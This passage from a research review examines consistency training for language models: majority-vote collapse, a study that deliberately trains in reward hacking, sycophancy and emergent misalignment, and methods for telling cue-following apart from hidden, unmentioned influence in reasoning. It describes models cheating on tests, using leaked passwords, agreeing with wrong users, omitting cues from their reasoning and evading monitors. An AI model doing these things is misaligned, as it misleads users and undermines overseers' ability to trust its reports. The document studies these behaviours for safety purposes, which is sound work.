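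Which answer wins often depends on chance. The table above assumed that the vote always reflects the true shares, but real samples vary. On the second question, with the wrong answer at 40% and the right one at 35%, a sample of eight answers would give the right answer more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time. Even with a sample of 64, this would happen about 30% of the time. Each win makes the winning answer more likely in later votes, so a few chance wins early in training can determine which answer the model ends up giving.

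For two close leaders, Hwang and colleagues derive the chance that the answer in second place wins in the end:

P = Pr( Z > g / (σ√η) )

Here g is the initial gap between the model's scores for the two answers, η is the size of a training step, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Z is a standard normal random variable. With no gap, the trailing answer has a 50% chance of winning. When g equals σ√η the chance is 16%, and at twice that gap it is 2%. Smaller steps favour the leader, whether or not it is right, because more votes take place before either answer gets far ahead.

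The formula treats each answer's score as separate, but in a network, updating one answer also changes the scores of the others. Hwang and colleagues measured this spillover before training and included it in a simulation. On multiple-choice questions, the simulation predicted which answers would win better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Without the spillover, the formula fitted the results only when they assumed steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

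These experiments covered three models, and every answer was a single token, so the timing may differ when a model reasons at length before answering. The models also trained repeatedly on the same questions, in sets of up to 64, whereas Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256 and studied the first pass through a large collection. This difference probably explains why one group finds that the effect of wrong votes persists and the other finds that it fades.

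### Frozen and moving targets

BCT and ACT also train for agreement, but their targets are fixed before training begins. Suppose a model trained with BCT began to answer 0 to everything. The target for the question about Australia's capital would still be Canberra. The loss on that question would be about 0.1 if the model gave Canberra a probability of 90%, and 6.9 if the probability had fallen to 0.1%. The loss would be similarly high on almost every question, so training would push the model away from answering 0. ACT has the same protection because the original activations differ from question to question, and a model that processed every prompt identically couldn't match them all.

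With a majority vote, the target changes as the model changes. Once most samples are 0, the label is 0, and a response of "Canberra" loses reward. Giving the same answer to every question is therefore one of the best solutions, although it would be one of the worst if the target were frozen.

But a frozen target preserves the original model's mistakes, so at best BCT would leave the model answering the two example questions correctly 55% and 35% of the time. A developer could instead freeze the original majority labels and reward the model for matching them. This would also block the constant answer, but it would teach the model the wrong answer to the second question.

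Freezing the labels also loses some of the benefit of majority voting. At step 20 of their run, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These labels were right on 33% of questions, nearly as often as the current model's 35%. But the resulting update produced only 63% of the useful change that correct answers would have produced, compared with 98% for the current model's labels. The researchers measured only this one update and didn't train a model on frozen labels from start to finish.

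Some methods compromise between the two. Shafayat and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the original, but they gave the penalty a very small weight and the model still collapsed. A larger weight might have prevented this, but it would also have limited what the model could learn. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method, Co-Rewarding, which takes its labels from a teacher that changes more slowly than the model in training, and checks agreement across related questions. A slow teacher makes errors less likely to compound, but it can still drift if the model stays wrong for long enough.

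### Remedies for wrong majorities

One approach is to trust close votes less. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the winning answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts training to how reliable the vote on each question seems. Both methods could help with the 40–35 question, where the vote is close, but neither has an obvious way to catch a misconception that 80% of the samples share.

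TTRL-Guard, another method in the survey, is meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. It tracks how often the leading answer changes, since frequent changes are a sign that no answer has locked in yet. Hwang and colleagues found that questions lock in early, so such a method has to act quickly.

Yang and colleagues instead reduced the weight of a question when its samples contained very few different answers, and combined this with a vote that takes the model's confidence into account. Together, the changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the three mathematics tests from 51.6% to 53.8%, still far below the 78.7% from training with correct answers.

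CoVo, a method from Zhang and colleagues, scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step of a response, it checks which of the sampled final answers the model rates most likely. The reward is higher when the steps consistently favor the answer that the response ends with. In the sucrose example, the reasoning leads to 68.4 grams, so an answer of 0 should score badly as long as another sample still gives 68.4. Once every sample gives 0, there is no other answer to compare, and by the method's formula each response gets a perfect consistency score. The researchers add a bonus for unusual reasoning to keep the samples varied. On a mathematics test, Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.2% with CoVo and 51.8% with a standard method that used correct answers.

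All of these methods depend on the model's own answers, as the survey notes about several of them, so they can do little when the model is consistently wrong. The remaining remedies use outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an external tool check the answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. This is probably the most direct fix, but it only works for questions that a tool can check.

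Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when performance peaks. This keeps most of the benefit, but it can't correct wrong answers that became fixed before training stopped.

Before majority-vote training, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama-3.2-3B model on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning that reached the correct answer. Majority-vote training then improved the model, and improved it more if the model had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The researchers think the examples taught the model to reach answers through reasoning that supports them, so later training had something better to reinforce than a memorised answer. The voting needed no answer key, but the researchers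 had used one to choose the fine-tuning examples.

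## Does consistency training remove misaligned behaviour or entrench it?

Majority-vote training can make a model almost certain of a wrong answer, because the labels come from the model itself. Bad behaviour could become entrenched in the same way. A model that already flatters its users or cheats on tasks may learn to do so more reliably if it trains on its own responses. Such behaviour is a form of misalignment, meaning that it conflicts with what the model's developers or users want. In its research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether consistency training can remove misalignment that a model starts with. AISI also warns that some methods of this kind could cause misalignment.

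Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at AISI by giving models a fault on purpose and then applying consistency training. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists study to learn about human biology. The study used four faults:

- Reward hacking is scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. The models trained on examples of cheating, such as code written only to pass the listed tests. The evaluation then gave them chances to pick a lenient grader or use a leaked password.
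- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. These models trained on risky financial advice, then answered open questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- A spurious correlation is a coincidence in the training data that a model learns to rely on. In the restaurant reviews used for training, the positive ones always mentioned ambiance and the negative ones never did. The test reviews reversed this.
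- For sycophancy, the models trained on about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6).

### Seven methods

In the one run that Africa and Mani describe in detail, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the cheating examples until it cheated about 76% of the time. The model then wrote three responses to each of 500 new prompts, and for each prompt the researchers kept the response to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. They trained the model on those 500 responses and measured how often it cheated afterwards.

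This method is called self-confidence. Four others also have the model generate its own training labels:

- Diverse decoding produces three responses with different search procedures, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
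- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model write one response and score it from 0 to 5. The model then trains on the response with the score attached.

The remaining two methods are BCT and ACT, which match a model's outputs or activations on wrapped prompts to those on clean ones.

Of these methods, only multi-view consistency, BCT and ACT compare the model's behaviour on different versions of a prompt. The other four are closer to general self-training, so "consistency" describes them only loosely, and their results are less direct evidence about training against a consistency relation.

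The researchers trained five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters five times per fault, using different random seeds. They also trained two 70-billion-parameter models once per fault, but only with the five label-generation methods, for a total of 108 model organisms. The paper reports 602 runs of consistency training, but its detailed results add up to 682, apparently because the reported total includes only 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, when each had 80.

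### Which faults became rarer

The size of the effect varied greatly between runs, so Africa and Mani mainly report sign consistency, the share of runs in which misalignment fell. A method with no systematic effect should have a share of around 50%. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlations in 50% and sycophancy in 25%.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from BCT and ACT. The table lists them separately from the label-generation methods, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

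| Fault | Average rate before (%) | Fell with label generation | Fell with ACT | Fell with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | 72 of 135 runs (53%) | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 77 of 120 runs (64%) | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | 66 of 133 runs (50%) | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 34 of 134 runs (25%) | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

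For reward hacking, the label-generation result is no evidence of a general benefit. Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 72 out of 135 about half the time. Individual methods did better. On the smaller models, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, by an average of 27.7 points. (The paper also gives 74% and 21.5 points, which include the 70-billion-parameter models.)

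Sign consistency has some weaknesses as a measure. It counts a drop of 0.1 points the same as a drop of 50 points. It also groups runs with no change with runs where misalignment rose, so the 25% for sycophancy doesn't mean sycophancy rose in the other 75%. The significance tests treat every run as independent, although several runs start from each model organism.

Some of the success of ACT and BCT may come from damage to the models. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. A model that can no longer write working code can't cheat on a coding task, and the coding evaluation has a separate "failed" category that doesn't count as cheating. The emergent misalignment test is less affected because it discards incoherent responses. The MMLU scores are doubtful, though, because the 482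 label-generation runs on smaller models average 52% when grouped by method and about 33% when grouped by model, and these can't both be right.

### When choosing the best answer makes things worse

Africa and Mani offer an explanation for why the same training can reduce one fault and increase another. They start with methods that generate several candidate responses and keep the one with the highest score. Their proposition is that if the probability of a response being misaligned rises with its score, selection makes misalignment more common, and considering more candidates never makes it less common. If that probability falls as the score rises, the opposite happens.

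Suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half get a low one. Of the high scorers, 60% are misaligned, and of the low scorers, 20%. A single response is then misaligned 40% of the time. With two candidates, there is a 75% chance that at least one has a high score, so the chosen response is misaligned with probability

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

With four candidates, the chance of at least one high score is 93.75%, and the overall misalignment rate rises to 57.5%. It can never pass 60%, the rate among high scorers. If we swap the two groups' misalignment rates, so that 20% of high scorers are misaligned, the overall rate falls from 40% to 30% with two candidates and 22.5% with four.

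The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to increase with the number of candidates. The misalignment rate of the chosen response is the average of η at that highest score, so adding candidates raises the rate if η increases with the score and lowers it if η decreases.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for the change when a reward model picks the best of N responses:

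change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 if a response shows the bad behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than this one. The covariance is taken over the model's responses. In the example with two candidates, the covariance is 0.05 if there are no ties, which gives the same increase of 10 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues study reward models that learn from human preferences. If the people comparing responses prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and selecting for a high score then makes the language model more sycophantic.

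### Why selection explains little of the result

The proposition is correct, but it requires that scores predict misalignment, and in these experiments they mostly didn't. Africa and Mani sorted candidates into ten groups by score and measured the share of each group that was misaligned. In most cases, that share varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. One 70-billion-parameter model cheated in 47% to 56% of responses depending on the group, so even always choosing from the worst group would have raised the rate by only a few points.

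One curve, for reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did have a clear slope. The appendix presents it as a case where selection should increase cheating, but also describes the top-scoring responses as cheating less than the bottom-scoring ones. Under the proposition, selection should therefore reduce cheating, and label generation did reduce it on this model, by an average of 14.9 points.

The researchers also varied the number of candidates when testing reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B. Self-rewarding had its largest effect with one candidate, reducing cheating by 22.0%, and had no effect with eight. Diverse decoding reduced cheating by 14.6% with one candidate but increased it by 9.8% with two. Selection can't explain the reductions with one candidate, since there was nothing to choose from.

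The sizes of these effects are hard to trust. The paper gives a starting rate of 22.78%, although the same model cheated about 76% of the time in the detailed example. For a related experiment that replaced some of the labels with another model's, the paper lists a reduction of 39.0% from the same starting rate, which is impossible if the figures are percentage points. The two conditions with no labels replaced should have matched, but their reductions were 19.5% and 24.9%. The comparison with a single candidate is still informative because it depends on whether an effect appears without selection, not on its exact size.

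### How much does consistency add?

If selection isn't necessary, perhaps training on the model's own responses is enough. Africa and Mani tested this with greedy self-training. The model writes one response to each prompt, taking the most likely token at every step, and then trains on that response without any scoring, filtering or comparison.

They also tried selecting responses with an external reward model, as developers commonly do when training commercial models. The table shows how often each fault decreased in the smaller models, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. They ran the two control methods on four of the five smaller models.

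| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-training | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 30% (−0.7) |
| External reward model | 65% (−6.2) | 75% (−0.5) | 10% (+1.5) |
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 24% (+7.8) |
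| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 24% (+6.0) |

Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking by an average of 7.1 points, more than three of the five label-generation methods. The average across those five methods was 9.1 points. For emergent misalignment, self-refinement was the only one of the five with an average effect above 2 points. So on these two faults, most of the benefit of label generation probably comes from self-training, not consistency. Diverse decoding is a clear exception on reward hacking, but it uses a separate ranking model, which may add information that the model in training lacks.

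Africa and Mani attribute most of the effect to what they call distributional shift, the difference between the responses used for training and the ones the model would normally write. They measure this as the average of

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

over prompts, where P is the model's own distribution over responses and Q is the distribution of training labels. The sum is zero when the two are identical. A large shift shows that training could change the model, but not whether the change will be good or bad, and the paper leaves a full causal explanation open.

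The study doesn't include a control group trained on unrelated text. Any further fine-tuning might weaken a fault that the researchers had only just trained into a model, and such a group would show how much of the improvement is ordinary forgetting.

The greedy control gave a different result for sycophancy, which barely changed on average, while four of the five label-generation methods increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that selection or scoring causes the increase. But the score curves for sycophancy were also nearly flat, which should rule out selection there too. Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the largest increases, although in their standard form neither chooses between candidates. Some other part of those procedures, such as asking a model to review its own draft, may well make models more sycophantic, but that can't be the mechanism in the proposition.

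The evidence for the difference is also fairly weak. When the researchers compared matching pairs of runs, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than greedy self-training, by 7.2 points, and they didn't correct that test for multiple comparisons. Most of the methods also sampled responses at random, while the control always took the most likely token, which could matter too.

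### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Brittle faults take many forms and easily disappear when the prompt or the sampling changes, while stable faults appear in much the same form each time.

Suppose a model solves a task honestly 28% of the time and uses each of six different tricks 12% of the time. It cheats in 72% of its responses, but the honest solution is its most common response. Training towards the most common response would make it more honest. If it instead used a single trick 72% of the time, the same training would make it cheat more.

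To look for this difference, the researchers gave the same prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. The reward hacks varied. Some repeated a question to inflate a count, and others tried to guess the test cases.

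This fits the explanation, but it compares two different models. A more direct test would be to take one model, vary the prompt or the sampling, and measure how often its fault still appears. If the explanation is right, that measurement should predict, before training begins, whether training will strengthen the fault.

Some other findings fit the example less well. The paper defines emergent misalignment as coherent, yet it decreased more often than any other fault. If the example held in general, greedy self-training would make a mostly sycophantic model more sycophantic, but on average it didn't.

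At 70 billion parameters, there were ten label-generation runs for each fault. Reward hacking increased in all ten of its runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten of its own, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make cheating a stable fault for them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and each set of ten runs started from only two model organisms.

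### Why earlier studies found less sycophancy

Chua and colleagues found that BCT made GPT-3.5 much less sycophantic, and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* reports similar success with both BCT and ACT on Google's models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to how the models behaved before training. An ordinary model usually gives a good answer when the user hasn't offered an opinion, so training it to give the same answer when the user has offered one reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani's models were already systematically sycophantic, so the answers they were trained to repeat could be sycophantic too.

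This principle also fits the earlier success with inoculation prompting, where the clean prompts left out the instruction that triggered the bad behaviour. In tests by Gautam and Shah, an instruction to be malicious and evil produced misaligned responses 11% to 17% of the time after consistency training, compared with an average of about 60% for three models without any of this training.

But the principle doesn't fully explain the BCT and ACT results in Africa and Mani's own study. In their example, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong answer, 14. A response to the clean prompt can't agree with the user, because the user hasn't given an answer. It might contain a calculation error, but copying it should still teach the model to ignore the user's suggestion.

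The researchers' implementation may explain the increases in sycophancy under BCT and ACT. Earlier studies used frozen targets, but according to the appendix, these researchers recomputed the targets at every step, so errors could build up. The low exam scores suggest that something did go wrong, and a model that can no longer do the calculation may fall back on agreeing with the user. The increases are therefore weak evidence against BCT and ACT as other researchers have used them.

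For the label-generation methods, most of the increase in sycophancy came from the base (pretrained) version of Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose by an average of 19.8 points. It fell by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version, which its developer had trained further to act as an assistant. The average increase across all five smaller models was about 4 points, so the four other than base Llama must have averaged less than half a point.

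Africa and Mani think the protection comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. The two versions of Llama differ in other parts of their training too, so the comparison can't isolate RLHF. Such protection would also be surprising, since Shapira and colleagues show how RLHF can increase sycophancy. Either way, the result is reassuring for developers who start from an instruction-tuned model. Africa and Mani recommend that those who start from a base model, who have more reason to worry, reduce sycophancy before consistency training and check for it again afterwards.

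### Did the models become less safe in general?

Africa and Mani also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. A higher score means more harmful help. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani interpret the scale correctly in the main text and the results caption, but in one appendix passage they mistakenly treat higher scores as safer and conclude that the training restored safety.

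A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the models refused less often. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the test to measure how useful a response would be to someone with harmful intentions. The score for each response is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, but so does a response that is too vague or incoherent to help anyone. Souly and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of both willingness and ability.

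A model that has just trained on a narrow set of bad examples might score near zero on StrongREJECT because it refuses, or because it can't write a useful response. In the second case, consistency training may have restored some of that ability without making the model more willing to help. BCT fits this reading, since it left the models with an average StrongREJECT score of only 0.015 but also with exam scores near chance. Reporting refusals separately from the quality of the other responses would show how much of the increase came from fewer refusals and how much from better responses.

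### Faults made in a laboratory

All four faults came from brief fine-tuning, and the sycophancy training used only about 20 examples. A fault that a model acquires over months of ordinary training may be harder to remove, or may respond differently. Africa and Mani also left out runs where they failed to induce a fault, and dropped a planned fifth fault because they couldn't produce it reliably, so their results apply to faults that are easy to create on purpose.

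Several measurements use another language model as a judge. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o rated how well each response fitted human values on a scale from 0 to 100, and responses below 30 counted as misaligned. Moving that cut-off between 20 and 40 made little difference to how often misalignment fell. But this check found a fall in 96% to 99% of 75 runs, far more than the 72% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The check also can't detect bias in the judge's ratings.

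In the same check, the average reduction was 1.6 points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Africa and Mani take this as a sign that consistency training removes borderline responses and leaves the most harmful ones largely intact. However, fewer responses fall below 20 to begin with, so the reduction in points would be smaller there even if training removed the same proportion of each kind. Comparing the percentage removed at each level would be a better test.

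None of the experiments involved a model that deliberately hides its aims from its developers. Africa and Mani expect such deception to be coherent and goal-directed, which on their account would make it a stable fault that consistency training might strengthen. So far, that account is based on four much simpler faults and doesn't fit all of them.

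## Does the trained model stop following a cue, or only stop mentioning it?

A model's answers don't always reveal why it gave them, so developers worried about hidden faults also read the reasoning it writes before answering. BCT changes that reasoning too, because the model learns to reproduce a response to the clean prompt, which contained no cue to mention. Training therefore teaches the model both to ignore the cue and not to mention it.

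Take the question about Australia's capital with "I think the answer is (C)" added, where C is Melbourne. A model might reply, "The user suggests Melbourne, but parliament sits in Canberra, so the answer is (B)." That is a good reply, but BCT trains the model away from it because the target doesn't contain the first few words. If m is the probability that the model mentions the cue, the loss on a target y that doesn't mention it splits into two parts:

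−log p_θ(y | x′) = −log(1 − m) − log p_θ(y | x′, no mention)

The first part depends only on m, how often the model mentions the cue, and not on which answers it gives. It is 2.3 when m is 90%, 0.69 when m is 50%, and zero when m is zero.

The second part falls when the model stops following the cue, so perfect training would remove both the cue's influence and any mention of it. In practice, training is imperfect and has to carry over to new cues. If the model learns to stop mentioning new cues more reliably than it learns to resist them, it will still follow some of them without saying so. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta et al.) calls this obfuscation.

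Other methods create similar pressure. ACT pulls the model's activations towards those from a prompt with no cue. In the on-policy method from Han and colleagues, the frozen model scores each token without seeing the cue, so it would assign a low probability to any remark about the user's suggestion.

Han and colleagues also print a response from Qwen3-8B after BCT. The question was how inflation affects saving, and the prompt added "THE ANSWER IS C", although the right answer was D. The model argued for C, saying that households have to save more when their savings lose value. It never mentions the user's claim in the printed reasoning. One example can't show that BCT removed a mention, because the model might have left it out before training too.

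### How much there is to lose

GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned cues even before consistency training. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 responses that gave the cued answer, from GPT-3.5, the self-training control and the BCT model. For most cues, they found no mentions. GPT-3.5 and the control each mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of their responses, and the BCT model never did. GPT-3.5, the control and the BCT model mentioned the argument for a wrong answer in 4%, 14% and 6% of their responses, respectively.

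With so few mentions to lose, following cues less often was a clear improvement for GPT-3.5. For a model that often mentions cues, the improvement is less certain. Someone who relies on its reasoning will miss the answers that a cue changed without any mention, and their share is

hidden influence = switch rate × (1 − mention rate)

Training could halve a model's sycophancy and still increase the cue's hidden influence. Hidden influence is the share of all questions on which the model switches to the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Suppose a model switches on 40% of questions and mentions the cue in 70% of those cases, so its hidden influence is 12%. If training lowers both the switch rate and the mention rate to 20%, the hidden influence rises to 16%.

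Newer models mention cues more often, so training could remove more of these mentions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models that don't specialise in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models and found that they acknowledged a hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 responses it had influenced. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 84.9%, but a second way of judging its responses gave 94.7%.

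By September 2026, reading a model's reasoning had become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra sometimes evaded monitors in tests designed to make it try.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a user's suggestion might lead the model to consider an argument that then determines its answer. If the model gave the argument but left out the suggestion, its reasoning would be accurate but incomplete, and someone checking for sycophancy would need to know about the suggestion.

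### Rewarding only the final answer

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which Imran and colleagues introduced, compares how often an outcome occurs instead of comparing whole responses. For each question, the model writes N responses to the wrapped prompt and N to the clean one. A program then sets T(y) to 1 if response y ends in the cued answer and to 0 if it doesn't. With p as the share of cued answers on the wrapped prompt and p_ref as the share on the clean prompt, each response to the wrapped prompt gets the reward

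r(y) = −(p − p_ref) × (T(y) − p)

If the cued answer appears 70% of the time with the cue and 30% without it, the gap is 0.4 and the rewards are:

- −0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.12 for a response that gives the cued answer
- −0.4 × (0 − 0.7) = +0.28 for a response that gives any other answer

Reinforcement learning then makes the cued answer less common. When its share has fallen to 50%, the cued answer earns −0.10 and the other answer earns +0.10. At 30%, both rewards are zero. If the share falls further, to 20%, the signs reverse and the cued answer earns +0.08, so the model has no incentive to avoid an answer just because the user suggested it.

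The reward formula comes from minimising half the squared gap, ½(p − p_ref)². With p_ref held fixed, the slope of this quantity is (p − p_ref) times the slope of p, which reinforcement learning can estimate by weighting each response by T(y) − p. The reward is the product of (p − p_ref) and (T(y) − p), with the sign reversed so that training closes the gap. Estimating p from N responses adds an error of order 1/N, which is small for the 128 responses that Imran and colleagues used.

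RMCT gives +0.28 both to a response that mentions Melbourne before choosing Canberra and to one that chooses Canberra without mentioning the user, so it doesn't favor either response.

RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, which would help with framing bias. If a model recommends an operation 80% of the time when the prompt says "90% survival" and 50% of the time when it says "10% mortality", training could move both rates towards the average of 65%. The paper describes this option, but all its experiments used a clean prompt as the reference.

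### Measuring influence and mentions separately

Imran and colleagues compared BCT and RMCT on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B. Both models reasoned before answering. The only cue in training was an argument for a wrong option, which the user claimed to have read somewhere. The tests used this cue and five others from Chua and colleagues, including a user's suggestion and a wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn. The training questions came from two fairly easy sets, and the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert-level questions.

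For each test question x, the researchers took one response with the cue and one without. They set b(x) to 1 if the response with the cue gave the cued answer, and u(x) to 1 if the response without it did. The switch rate towards the cued answer over n questions is

S = (1/n) Σ max(0, b(x) − u(x))

One measure is the share of questions on which the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present. Another, the verbalisation rate, is the share of those switched responses that mention the cue.

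Counting mentions over all questions would make successful training look like concealment. For example, a model might switch its answer on 40 of 100 questions when given a cue, and mention the cue in 20 of those 40 responses. If training reduces this to 10 switches and 5 mentions, total mentions fall by three quarters, but the model still mentions the cue in half of the responses where it switches. The cue had no visible effect on the other answers, so not mentioning it there isn't concealment.

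The researchers counted as a mention any text that would make no sense without the cue, even if the reference was indirect. They warn that a reader who didn't know about the cue would probably notice fewer of these mentions, so a fall in the measured rate may overstate how much that reader would lose. A response in which the model refers to the user's suggestion but claims to have reached the same answer independently would also count, so a mention isn't necessarily an admission that the cue influenced the answer.

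### What happened to Llama and GPT-OSS

The table shows how each method changed the switch rate and the share of switched answers that mentioned the cue, compared with the original model.

| Model and cue | Switching, BCT | Switching, RMCT | Mentions, BCT | Mentions, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained cue | Fell most | Fell | Fell | No significant fall |
| Llama, average of five other cues | Fell | Fell about as much | Fell | No significant fall |
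| GPT-OSS, trained cue | Fell most | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| GPT-OSS, average of five other cues | No significant change | Fell | Fell | Rose |

BCT made both models mention cues much less often, including cues that were not in the training data. A control used the same procedure with clean prompts instead of wrapped ones, and the mention rate stayed close to its original level. The drop therefore seems to come from training on wrapped prompts with clean responses, not from fine-tuning in general.

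BCT reduced both following and mentioning of the trained cue. With the five other cues, GPT-OSS switched its answer about as often as before on average, but it mentioned the cue in fewer of those switches. BCT significantly increased switching when the cue was a planted earlier answer, the only cue that involved more than one turn of conversation.

BCT had smaller effects on switching than Chua and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because their test questions were much harder than their training questions, but they didn't test this.

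The hard questions cause another problem, because models often have to guess. Before training, Llama answered 13% of the clean questions correctly and GPT-OSS 11%. A model that gives the cued answer 20% of the time with or without the cue would appear to switch on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions, although the cue has no effect. When training weakens the cue's real influence, these chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain. There is less reason to mention the cue when it didn't cause the switch, so the verbalisation rate could fall without any increase in concealment.

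This probably doesn't explain the result for BCT. On Llama, RMCT reduced switching on the five other cues as much as BCT did, without significantly reducing mentions. On GPT-OSS, BCT reduced mentions of those cues even though switching hardly changed. The same explanation is more plausible for the drop in mentions of the trained cue after RMCT on GPT-OSS.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on wrongly labelled examples as well as arguments. BCT again greatly reduced mentions of the cue. RMCT reduced them much less, so it preserves most mentions but not necessarily all.

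RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computing. BCT trained on 4,096 examples, half of them wrapped prompts and half ordinary instructions. In earlier tuning, it had needed at least 2,000 wrapped prompts to reduce switching significantly. RMCT used only 64 questions, but the model wrote 256 responses to each, half with the cue and half without. That makes 16,384 responses, four times the number of BCT examples. RMCT is therefore most attractive when suitable questions are scarce or when keeping the model's mentions of the cue justifies the extra computing.

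These experiments used two small models and only multiple-choice questions. Imran and colleagues leave jailbreaks and larger models to future work, so the size of the effect in a leading commercial model is unknown.

### How a reward for answers can change the reasoning

RMCT can still discourage mentions of the cue if they tend to occur in responses that follow it. In the 70% example, suppose 50 of 100 responses mention the cue and 45 of those follow it, while only 25 of the other 50 do. The average reward is then −0.08 for responses that mention the cue and +0.08 for the rest, so training would make mentions less common even though the formula doesn't include them. If 35 responses in each group followed the cue, both averages would be zero and this pressure would disappear.

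Jacob Drori and others showed in 2025 that training only on a model's outputs can also make its reasoning look safer. The model may carry the style of its outputs over to its reasoning. Or, if safe-looking reasoning tends to come before safe-looking outputs, training may reinforce both. Imran and colleagues therefore don't claim that RMCT guarantees honest reasoning. They recommend choosing outcomes that can be judged from the final answer alone, and suggest that developers could add a separate reward for mentioning a cue. They didn't test that reward, and it might teach a model to mention cues that had no effect on its answer.

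### Matching rates by favouring one letter

RMCT's target changes during training because the clean rate changes with the model. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that ties this rate to its original value, but they didn't use it in their experiments. They argue that drift isn't a concern because they chose the cued option at random from the wrong answers, and nothing in the clean prompt identifies it.

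But a model can also match the two rates by giving every question the same letter. When Gupta and colleagues first trained Gemma-2-2B with RMCT, the model ended up doing this at every learning rate they had checked by then. They excluded such runs, but the version they kept still answered D to 54% of clean questions. A model that leans towards D will often seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C.

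RMCT had the best results of the four methods compared on cues left out of the training, but on Gemma much of its lead came from the preference for D. Compared with a version of the original model adjusted to favour similar letters, RMCT weakened those cues about as much as BCT did. On Llama, RMCT still led after the same adjustment. Like BCT, RMCT made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, so judging only the final answer didn't teach them which suggestions to accept.

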